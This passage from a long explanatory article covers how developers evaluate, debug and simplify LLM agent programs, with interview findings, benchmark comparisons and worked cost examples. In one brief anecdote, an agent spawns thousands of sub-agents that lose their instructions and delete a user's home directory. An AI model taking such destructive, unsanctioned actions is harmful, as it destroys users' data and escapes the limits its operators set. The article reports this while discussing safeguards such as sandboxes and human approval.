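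Developers in other fields have even less information to work with. The developers of the insurance system learn about some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals. A researcher who works on voice systems for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about tests in which users were delighted with results that the developers saw as bugs.

Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing records such as support tickets. They usually started with a small gold standard, collected real interactions and had experts review the additions. This doesn't settle every disagreement, because people's criteria change as they grade.

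The interviewees in Lyu and colleagues' study recommended deciding how to check an output before giving an agent the task. They also scored the smallest parts that anyone could judge, used code for as many checks as possible, and used model judges only for the rest. Survey respondents rated these practices effective at least 75% of the time, but their ratings are opinions and don't measure whether the practices improved programs.

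### Reading that falls on one expert

Even a team with good scores may not know what to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". Teams collected evaluation data but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. An interviewee who works on legal research said that a signal as simple as a user's thumbs-down can't show which failure occurred either.

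Someone who knows the subject therefore has to look at the cases. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees described working with experts like this, often throughout a project. Labelling 30 failures would take 13.5 hours at the pace of Zhang and colleagues' experts, and the expert may have to read a new set after a large repair. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort.

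Often the expert is also the only person who knows why something is done a certain way. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that he has to ask his coworkers why they wrote a piece of code as they did, and that a model can't ask them. Some teams now write such knowledge down as reusable instructions for the agent. Survey respondents rated this effective in 83.8% of their ratings.

Teams reduce the amount of reading in several ways. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study have a model judge rate its confidence in each answer. The program then sends the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others to an expert. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees let users choose a reason for their dissatisfaction from a menu, so each complaint arrives with a rough category. Another interviewee links every test to a written requirement, which makes it clear what has failed.

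Better viewers may also help. *AgentStepper* (Hutter, 2026) describes a debugger that lets a developer pause a software agent at a chosen step and edit the prompt or tool call before the agent continues. Hutter reports that the debugger helped people interpret traces in a 12-person study.

### The last 20 per cent

The best-known account of programs that stall comes from Dexter Horthy, founder of HumanLayer, which sells a way for people to give agents feedback and approval. AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, summarises his argument that agent frameworks quickly get a project to 70–80% quality, and that the trouble begins when the remaining failures matter to customers. His talk *12-factor Agents* (Horthy, 2025) describes developers who reach about 80%, read through a framework's code to find out how it builds the prompt, and then start again.

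The 70–80% range is Dex Horthy's impression from his own work and from talking to company founders. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees used the same range as an example of where an agent might stall. In *12 Factor Agents* (2025), Horthy argues that even 90% isn't good enough, since nobody would accept a website that crashed on one page in ten.

Progress slows after the most common failure is fixed. Suppose a program fails on 20 of 100 cases. Twelve of the failures have the same cause, and the other eight each have a different one. Fixing the shared cause can add 12 points, but each later repair adds only 1. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, the developer would need about 780 test cases for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, even if the repair broke nothing. The overall score is therefore nearly useless for judging these later repairs. She can instead collect or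 write several cases that should trigger the rare failure and test the repair on those.

Some of the most harmful failures are rare. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents' contexts overflowed, they lost their instructions, and they deleted the user's home directory.

Many teams limit the damage instead of trying to remove every cause. Pan and colleagues found some agents that could read a live system but not change it, and others whose changes first had to pass checks in a sandbox. Horthy suggests that code should stop an agent after about three errors in a row and perhaps call a person. He also recommends human approval for risky actions. His company sells this, but Lyu and colleagues' interviewees gave similar advice. In their survey, enforcing serious restrictions outside the prompt was rated effective in 80.8% of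 ratings.

### Frameworks that hide the prompt

An agent framework is a library that supplies common parts of an agent, such as the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. Some frameworks also write much of the prompt. The developer enters a role, a goal and a list of tools, and may never see the full text the model receives. Horthy thinks this is a good way to start but says the hidden prompt is often hard to adjust later. He advises developers to keep prompts in their own code, where they can edit and test them.

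Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own code instead of using a framework, mainly because they needed to connect to their company's systems, the basic loop was easy to write, and security rules prohibited some outside libraries. They didn't give hidden prompts as a main reason, so the evidence for that complaint comes mainly from Horthy. In the survey, by contrast, 61% of respondents used a framework. The interviews began with teams at major technology companies, which may find it easier to write their own code.

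Public discussions suggest other reasons frameworks become a burden. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,710 discussions from agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About a quarter of the problems concerned when a task should stop, including agents that ran in endless loops. Conflicts between software versions affected more than 23% of projects. LangChain and AutoGen were good for quick prototypes but the hardest to maintain, which fits Horthy's story of fast starts and later trouble.

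*What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025) drew on Stack Overflow and on 64,098 reported issues from 18 agent projects. Its five main groups of problems include control over the order of steps and mismatches between what models send and what tools expect. Such studies miss problems that developers solve without posting about them.

A developer who wants to keep her framework can record the full prompt in the trace. She can then see what the framework sent, even if changing it is still awkward.

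### Repairs that break other cases

Leahy and Alfour complain that fixing one evaluation often breaks others, with no way to predict which. They compare this to a former Oracle employee's online account of work on the company's database. After changing a single line, developers reportedly had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then deal with thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour's company, Conjecture, sells an alternative to ordinary prompting, so they have a reason to describe the problem at its worst.

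Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described two difficulties that are less severe in ordinary software. Normal variation between runs can look like a new failure, and running every test after every change can cost too much.

Several teams save money by running a representative subset of the tests first. Suppose a full test has 500 cases and costs £40, and the developer makes 20 changes a day. Running the full test after every change would cost £800 a day. Running 50 cases after each change and all 500 at night would cost £120. But if a change breaks 5 of the 500 cases, a random subset of 50 has only a 41% chance of including one of them. The developer will often discover the problem only after the nightly test, and then has to work out which of the day's changes caused it.

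This is easier if she has saved every version of her prompts. One interviewee commits the agent's written instructions with the code so that the team can restore both.

### Model updates

A program can also get worse when nobody on the team has changed it, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". When the provider updates the model, the agent can start to plan or use its tools differently. Prompts and rules that made up for an old weakness may then be useless or harmful. One interviewee described rules that had helped a weaker model as "shackles" on a stronger one.

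Pan and colleagues found the same problem. One team kept older models running alongside new ones because the new ones broke some of its workflows. Several teams avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade. Prompts need adjusting too, but that usually takes much less work than retraining.

An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study suggested separating the parts of a program that any model will need from those that only compensate for a current model's weakness. He put fast checks and context management in the first group. Survey respondents rated this separation effective 67.9% of the time, less often than the other practices described here. The separation may be hard to apply because developers have to guess what the next model will do well. A more direct method is to keep the old model available where possible, run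 the development cases on the new one, and then try removing the workarounds one at a time.

### Time and money

Most respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey (66%) could accept response times of minutes or longer. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had systems that could work in the background, and 5 needed answers in real time. Speed was the main difficulty for the teams building voice agents. Of the four teams with strict time limits, three used models trained further for their task, and the fourth used techniques such as storing earlier results.

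The interviewed teams also considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. Cost probably matters more than this suggests, because a program that costs too much is unlikely to reach customers. One of the few teams that used open models had so many requests that a commercial model would have been too expensive.

Evaluation may take more work. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling cases. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that people spend a lot of time building a realistic test environment, and that the final score doesn't show this effort.

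### Ought's six needs, three years later

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues listed six things that would have to improve before models could run iterated decomposition mostly by themselves. As of late 2026, progress on them has been uneven.

| Need | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many iterations a day | Mostly met where code can score the results |
| More complex decompositions | Met in research, uncommon in deployed systems |
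| Developer tools that lead from a wrong result to its cause and a repair | Partly met |
| Tools that models can use | Met, though their diagnoses are often wrong |
| Decomposition and debugging at run time | Partly met |
| Costs closer to those of an end-to-end call | Partly met, mainly for repeated tasks |

Iteration has become much faster. Sixteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they now write software faster with agents, and systems such as Meta-Harness can search for better programs automatically. But when a person has to judge the results, the time that takes still limits how fast practitioners can iterate.

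Ought found the decompositions of its time fairly simple, even those with hundreds of model calls. Researchers have since built much longer ones, although MAKER's million steps were nearly identical. Pan and colleagues' interviews describe some systems with more than 20 subtasks. But most deployed agents stop for human intervention within 10 steps, because their developers chose control over capability. Complexity may no longer be a goal for those developers.

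Trace viewers, replay and debuggers now provide much of what Ought wanted from developer tools. The gap that van der Maden and colleagues found in 2025 suggests that many teams either don't have these tools or can't use a trace to fix the problem. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,268 bug reports and code samples, gives the same impression, describing agents as difficult and costly to debug.

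The clearest progress is in tools that models can use. Meta-Harness is close to what Ought described, though Canale and Soulis's replays show that models' diagnoses still need testing.

Agents already divide tasks at run time, but Ought also wanted the program to find and repair faults as it ran. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* treats correcting a run in progress as one of two ways to turn a diagnosis into a repair, so researchers are working on it. Companies remain cautious. Only one of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied let an agent explore without a set workflow, and it did so in a sandbox.

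Some repeated tasks have become cheaper, as in Malik's network system, but only compared with using a full agent. Ought wanted decompositions that could compete on cost with a single end-to-end call.

### What became of Elicit's method and Tactics

Ought developed iterated decomposition while working on Elicit, but Elicit was still using the one-paragraph baseline when the 2023 paper appeared. The paper shows that the method produced better test programs, but it doesn't show that Elicit's users received them or how Elicit works today.

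Conjecture did turn its ideas into a product, Tactics. The product page *Tactics*, as it stood in August 2025, calls the product the foundation of Cognitive Emulation and promises that users can "review every step of the process". Tactics seems to be the commercial form of CTAC, the language in the 2024 roadmap. Conjecture was still looking for new partners and was building custom systems for selected companies. The page gives no figures for customers or accuracy, so it doesn't show how well Tactics worked.

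## Deciding when to stop, or to return to a single call

Developers add most steps because the current model can't do something reliably, but a newer model may soon be able to. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent on WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 workplace tasks, completed 43% of them in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. A step that repaired half of the best agent's failures would have added about 28 points in 2024 but only about 1 point in 2026.

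### Steps that hold a stronger model back

Some developers argue that old steps can become harmful as well as unnecessary. Martin (2025) bases this argument on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a task. He follows advice from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI to add the structure that today's models need and remove it later, because that structure will limit further improvement.

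Martin learned this from a web research program he released in late 2024. One model call divided the user's request into report sections, and parallel calls then researched and wrote them. He avoided tool calls because models often got them wrong. Within months models had become much better at using tools, but his program couldn't benefit. It also divided every request into sections, even when that was a poor way to research the question, and the finished sections sometimes didn't fit together.

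Martin replaced the fixed workflow with agents that planned their own research, but each agent still wrote its own section, so the reports remained disjointed. He then moved all the writing into one final step. This version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which put it in the top ten. He gives no scores for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Burleigh (2026), in *Build Capabilities, Not Factories*, describes spending months on a research pipeline with more than 10,000 lines of code, then replacing it in a weekend with four command-line tools and a prompt of about 500 lines. He found the new reports at least as good as the old ones, but he judged them himself and ran no formal evaluation. He still recommends pipelines for weaker models and for jobs where speed matters more than quality.

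Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* compares two versions of an agent that answers questions about company data. The old version had 17 tools, and the new one can only run commands on files and query the database. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 in the published code. The new version answered all five test questions correctly, compared with four for the old one, and took 77 seconds on average instead of 275. One extra correct answer is too little to show that accuracy improved. The gain in speed is more convincing, because the new version was still about 2.6 times as fast on average when the old version's slowest question was excluded. Vercel says the change worked only because its data files were already well documented.

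The best numerical support for the objection comes from *OOPMAS* (2026), which presents a system that writes a new workflow for every question. With the weak model GPT-5-nano, it scored 51.0%, while a fixed workflow from another system, AFlow, scored 65.4%. With GPT-5.2, the OOPMAS system scored 92.4% and beat AFlow's fixed workflow by about 27 points. AFlow searched for a separate workflow for each model, but the much stronger model seems to have done no better with its workflow than the weak one did, scoring about 65%. The developers tested their own system, so the result needs independent confirmation.

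### Other reasons to keep a step

A step can still be useful if it adds no accuracy. It may make the program cheaper, faster, more repeatable or easier to check.

Qi and colleagues are right that even a much stronger model can't guarantee that every required step runs, but the guarantee matters less as errors get rarer. A model that chooses correctly 99.99% of the time has a 99.5% chance of making 50 correct choices in a row. That is probably enough for summarising web pages, but not for deciding when to freeze a live server.

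Cost can also favour fixed steps. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared a script with an autonomous agent on a healthcare reporting task on one web portal with a fairly stable layout. The two were equally reliable, but the agent cost $0.187 per report and the script $0.030. At 1,000 reports a month, the script saves only $157, so a day of repairs after a change to the portal could cancel the saving. The study didn't fully test changing layouts, where an agent should do better. Malik also reports large savings from fixed workflows, though not from a controlled comparison.

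Savings from avoiding model calls may shrink as models get cheaper. On WorkBench, the open model Qwen3.5 beats GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Sometimes only part of the hand-built structure is out of date. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig (2025) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose developers kept its search algorithm but replaced the hand-written evaluation of positions with a small neural network. It has been the top program since 2020. Raykar (2025) similarly distinguishes between parts of language model programs. He would make hand-built parts easy to remove if models are likely to learn the task, but thinks a simple classification step in a pipeline can stay.

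### Fixed workflows and free agents on the same model

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares a single call, a fixed workflow and a free agent on 19 tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three. The single call had no tools. The workflow and the agent had the same tools, including narrower model calls, but the agent chose the order in which to use them. The table shows some of the tasks, followed by the averages for all 19.

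| Task | Fixed workflow | Free agent | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Tax calculations | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Work with medical records | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Questions about dates | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Maths problems with tables | 90% | 97% | 87% |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% |
| Average score, all tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% |
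| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The fixed workflow scored highest on 11 tasks, the free agent on 5 and the single call on 3. The fixed workflow did best where the procedure was known in advance, as in tax calculations and scheduling. The agent did best on some short puzzles and on customer service, where the next step depends on the customer. The agent's tool calls often failed because they contained errors.

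These averages exaggerate the value of separate steps. Two of the tasks, medical records and customer service, can't be done without tools. On the other 17, the fixed workflow averaged 63% and the single call 52%. Kumar and colleagues had also spent about six weeks improving the workflows. When they tuned the single-call prompts too, the single call's average over all 19 tasks rose from 47% to 56%, closing more than half the gap with the fixed workflow. Much of this gain came from describing a procedure in the prompt.

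For three tasks, an automatic search for better workflows wrote ordinary code that needed no model calls, so the developer could have removed the model and kept the steps. One such program raised the score for planning trips from 21% to 100%. The benchmark's questions were regular enough for code to read, but real requests may not be.

### Several calls against one

Programs with several calls often use more computation than a single call, so a higher score may come from the extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single call with five designs that use several calls, including debates and sequences of steps, on questions that require combining several facts. Both kinds of program get the same number of reasoning tokens.

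The single call was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every token budget except the smallest. Averaged over the models and datasets, it scored 29.0% with 100 tokens, while a sequence of steps scored 36.4%. With 500 tokens, the single call scored 39.0% and the sequence scored 37.6%.

In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 500-token budget scored 66% on one dataset using a sequence of calls and 60% using a single call. But Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini's token limits were unreliable, so the two budgets may not have been equal.

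They explain the overall result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the right answer, C is everything given to the single call, and M is the messages passed between steps. I measures how much information one variable contains about another. Because the program produces the messages from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does.

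Steps can still help in two ways that the theorem doesn't rule out. A real model may overlook facts in a long or confusing context, so a step that selects the relevant text can improve the answer. A tool can also bring in information that wasn't in C, as the order lookup does in the refund program, so the theorem gives no reason to remove that lookup.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with six multi-agent designs, using GPT-4.1 on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. They ran everything three times with the same step limits, but didn't equalise token use. The single agent scored 76.65%. Only one multi-agent design scored higher, at 79.70%, and it used 27% more tokens. About two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one reasoning benchmark.

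ChatEval, a design in which agents discuss their answers, had results that varied widely between tasks. It scored 85% on following precise instructions, compared with 63% for a single agent, but 4% on competition maths, compared with 49%. Overall, it used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. On 371 school maths problems, the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. A developer could find this fault by comparing the first and last answers in the traces.

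The benefit of steps may also come from following the procedure rather than from making separate calls. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had one agent carry out the steps of multi-agent workflows in a single conversation. The agent matched or slightly exceeded the original workflows and cost much less, mainly because the model could reuse earlier computation. But every step could see the whole conversation, so this version loses the protection of withholding information.

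Long inputs are a clearer reason to divide the work. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, used one model to match passages in ancient texts with their English translations. On 452 mostly short texts, a single call and an agent both recovered 93–94% of the matches. The agent returned correctly structured output for all 452 texts and the single call for 437. On ten long texts, the difference in recovered matches was much larger:

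| Program | Whole text | Text cut into chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 71% | 93% |
| Agent | 84% | 93% |
| Agent with a second model checking | 92% | 93% |

Splitting the text helped the single call as much as adding an agent and a checker did. But Metzger used the known correct matches to decide where to cut. A real program would have to decide without them and might do worse.

### When to stop adding steps

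A developer can estimate whether the next change is worth making from her failure counts:

net value = cases × [(share fixed − share broken) × cost of one error − extra running cost] − cost of the change

"Cases" means the number of cases the program will handle before she expects to replace the step or the model. "Share fixed" is the share of all cases she expects the change to correct, and "share broken" is the share of all cases she expects it to turn from right to wrong.

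The numbers in this example are invented. The expense program now gets 12 of 200 new development claims wrong. The company handles 1,000 claims a month, an error costs £15 on average, and the developer plans for six months, or 6,000 claims. The first two repairs would each add 1p to the running cost of each claim.

| Cause | Failures | Expected repairs | New errors | Cost of the change | Net value |
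|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in a foreign currency | 6 | 80% of them | 0.2% of claims | £900 | £1,020 |
| Two expenses in one claim | 4 | 50% of them | 0.5% of claims | £1,350 | −£960 |
| Each of two isolated mistakes | 1 | All | None | £600 | −£150 |

For the first row, the calculation is 6,000 × [(0.024 − 0.002) × £15 − £0.01] − £900 = £1,020. She should make that change and then stop, even though the program will still get nearly 4% of claims wrong. The most she could save over six months, by correcting all 12 failures, is 6,000 × 0.06 × £15 = £5,400, so any plan that costs more than this would lose money.

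The estimate is rough because six failures in 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The currency repair would lose about £130 at the lower rate and gain about £3,500 at the higher rate. She can reasonably go ahead, since the possible loss is small.

The decision also depends on how long the repair will be in use. The currency repair pays for itself after about 2,800 claims, so if a new model will read foreign receipts correctly in two months, she should wait.

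She should calculate the cost of rare, expensive errors separately. A mistake that affects one claim in 10,000 but costs £20,000 each time has an expected cost of £12,000 over the six months. Her 200 development claims probably contain no example of it, so she has to think of such errors herself and block them in code.

### After a model upgrade

A new model is a reason to test the program's structure again. Anthropic describes how one of its engineers did this with a system that writes complete applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator used the application and reported bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. But it produced a playable game, while the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

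The engineer first tried to simplify the system by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed to work feature by feature and built coherently for over two hours. The planner stayed because without it the generator produced applications with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but checked the work only at the end. In a music program, it found a record button that didn't record anything.

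The engineer judged individual applications and didn't score a large test set, so this is an example of the method and only weak evidence about which parts other programs need. A developer with scored cases can be more systematic:

1. Run the old program and a single end-to-end call on the same development cases, both with the new model. Give the single call all the documents and a clear description of the procedure.
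2. If the single call is accurate enough, compare its cost, speed and ease of checking with the program's. Return to it if the steps offer nothing more.
3. Otherwise, remove one step, run the whole program several times, and read the cases that changed. Restore the step if the loss is larger than a limit she set beforehand.
4. After each permanent removal, test the remaining steps again. Two checks may catch the same errors, so that either can go but not both.
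5. Score the final version on held-out cases, and keep the old version in case she needs to restore it.

A small test can miss the harm from removing a step. Even if 100 cases show no new errors, the true rate of new errors could still be about 3%. Developers should be especially slow to remove a step that prevents a rare but serious mistake.

It helps a developer to write down why she added each step. She can retest a reason like "the model can't call tools reliably" when the model is upgraded, while "the model can't see our order database" will remain true after any upgrade. With such notes, Martin might have noticed sooner that he was still making separate agents write separate sections.

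### When checking costs accuracy

A single call may become slightly more accurate than a program whose steps are easier to check. The developer can then compare how serious the errors from each are after people have reviewed the results and corrected the mistakes they found.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single call gets 97% of 1,000 monthly claims right and the stepwise program gets 95% right. The stepwise program makes 20 more errors, which cost £300 at £15 each. But code can compare the program's intermediate values and flag 60 claims, including 35 of the 50 it got wrong. A clerk reviews each flagged claim for 50p and corrects 28 of the 35 errors.

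| | Single call | Stepwise program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 30 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 28 |
| Cost of remaining errors | £450 | £330 |
| Cost of review | £0 | £30 |
| Total | £450 | £360 |

The single call has no intermediate values to compare, so a clerk would have to check each claim by redoing it from the beginning. If that cost £2 per claim, checking them all would cost more than the errors, which average 45p per claim (3% of £15).

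The stepwise program is £90 a month cheaper here, despite being less accurate. The single call would be cheaper if it got more than 97.6% of claims right, assuming equal running costs, or if the clerk caught fewer errors. The company can measure how many errors the clerk catches by planting mistakes.

This calculation leaves out some benefits of checking. Readable steps make the next fault easier to find, and an employee may be entitled to know why the company refused her claim. If the company must give a reason it can verify, it should choose the most accurate program that provides one.
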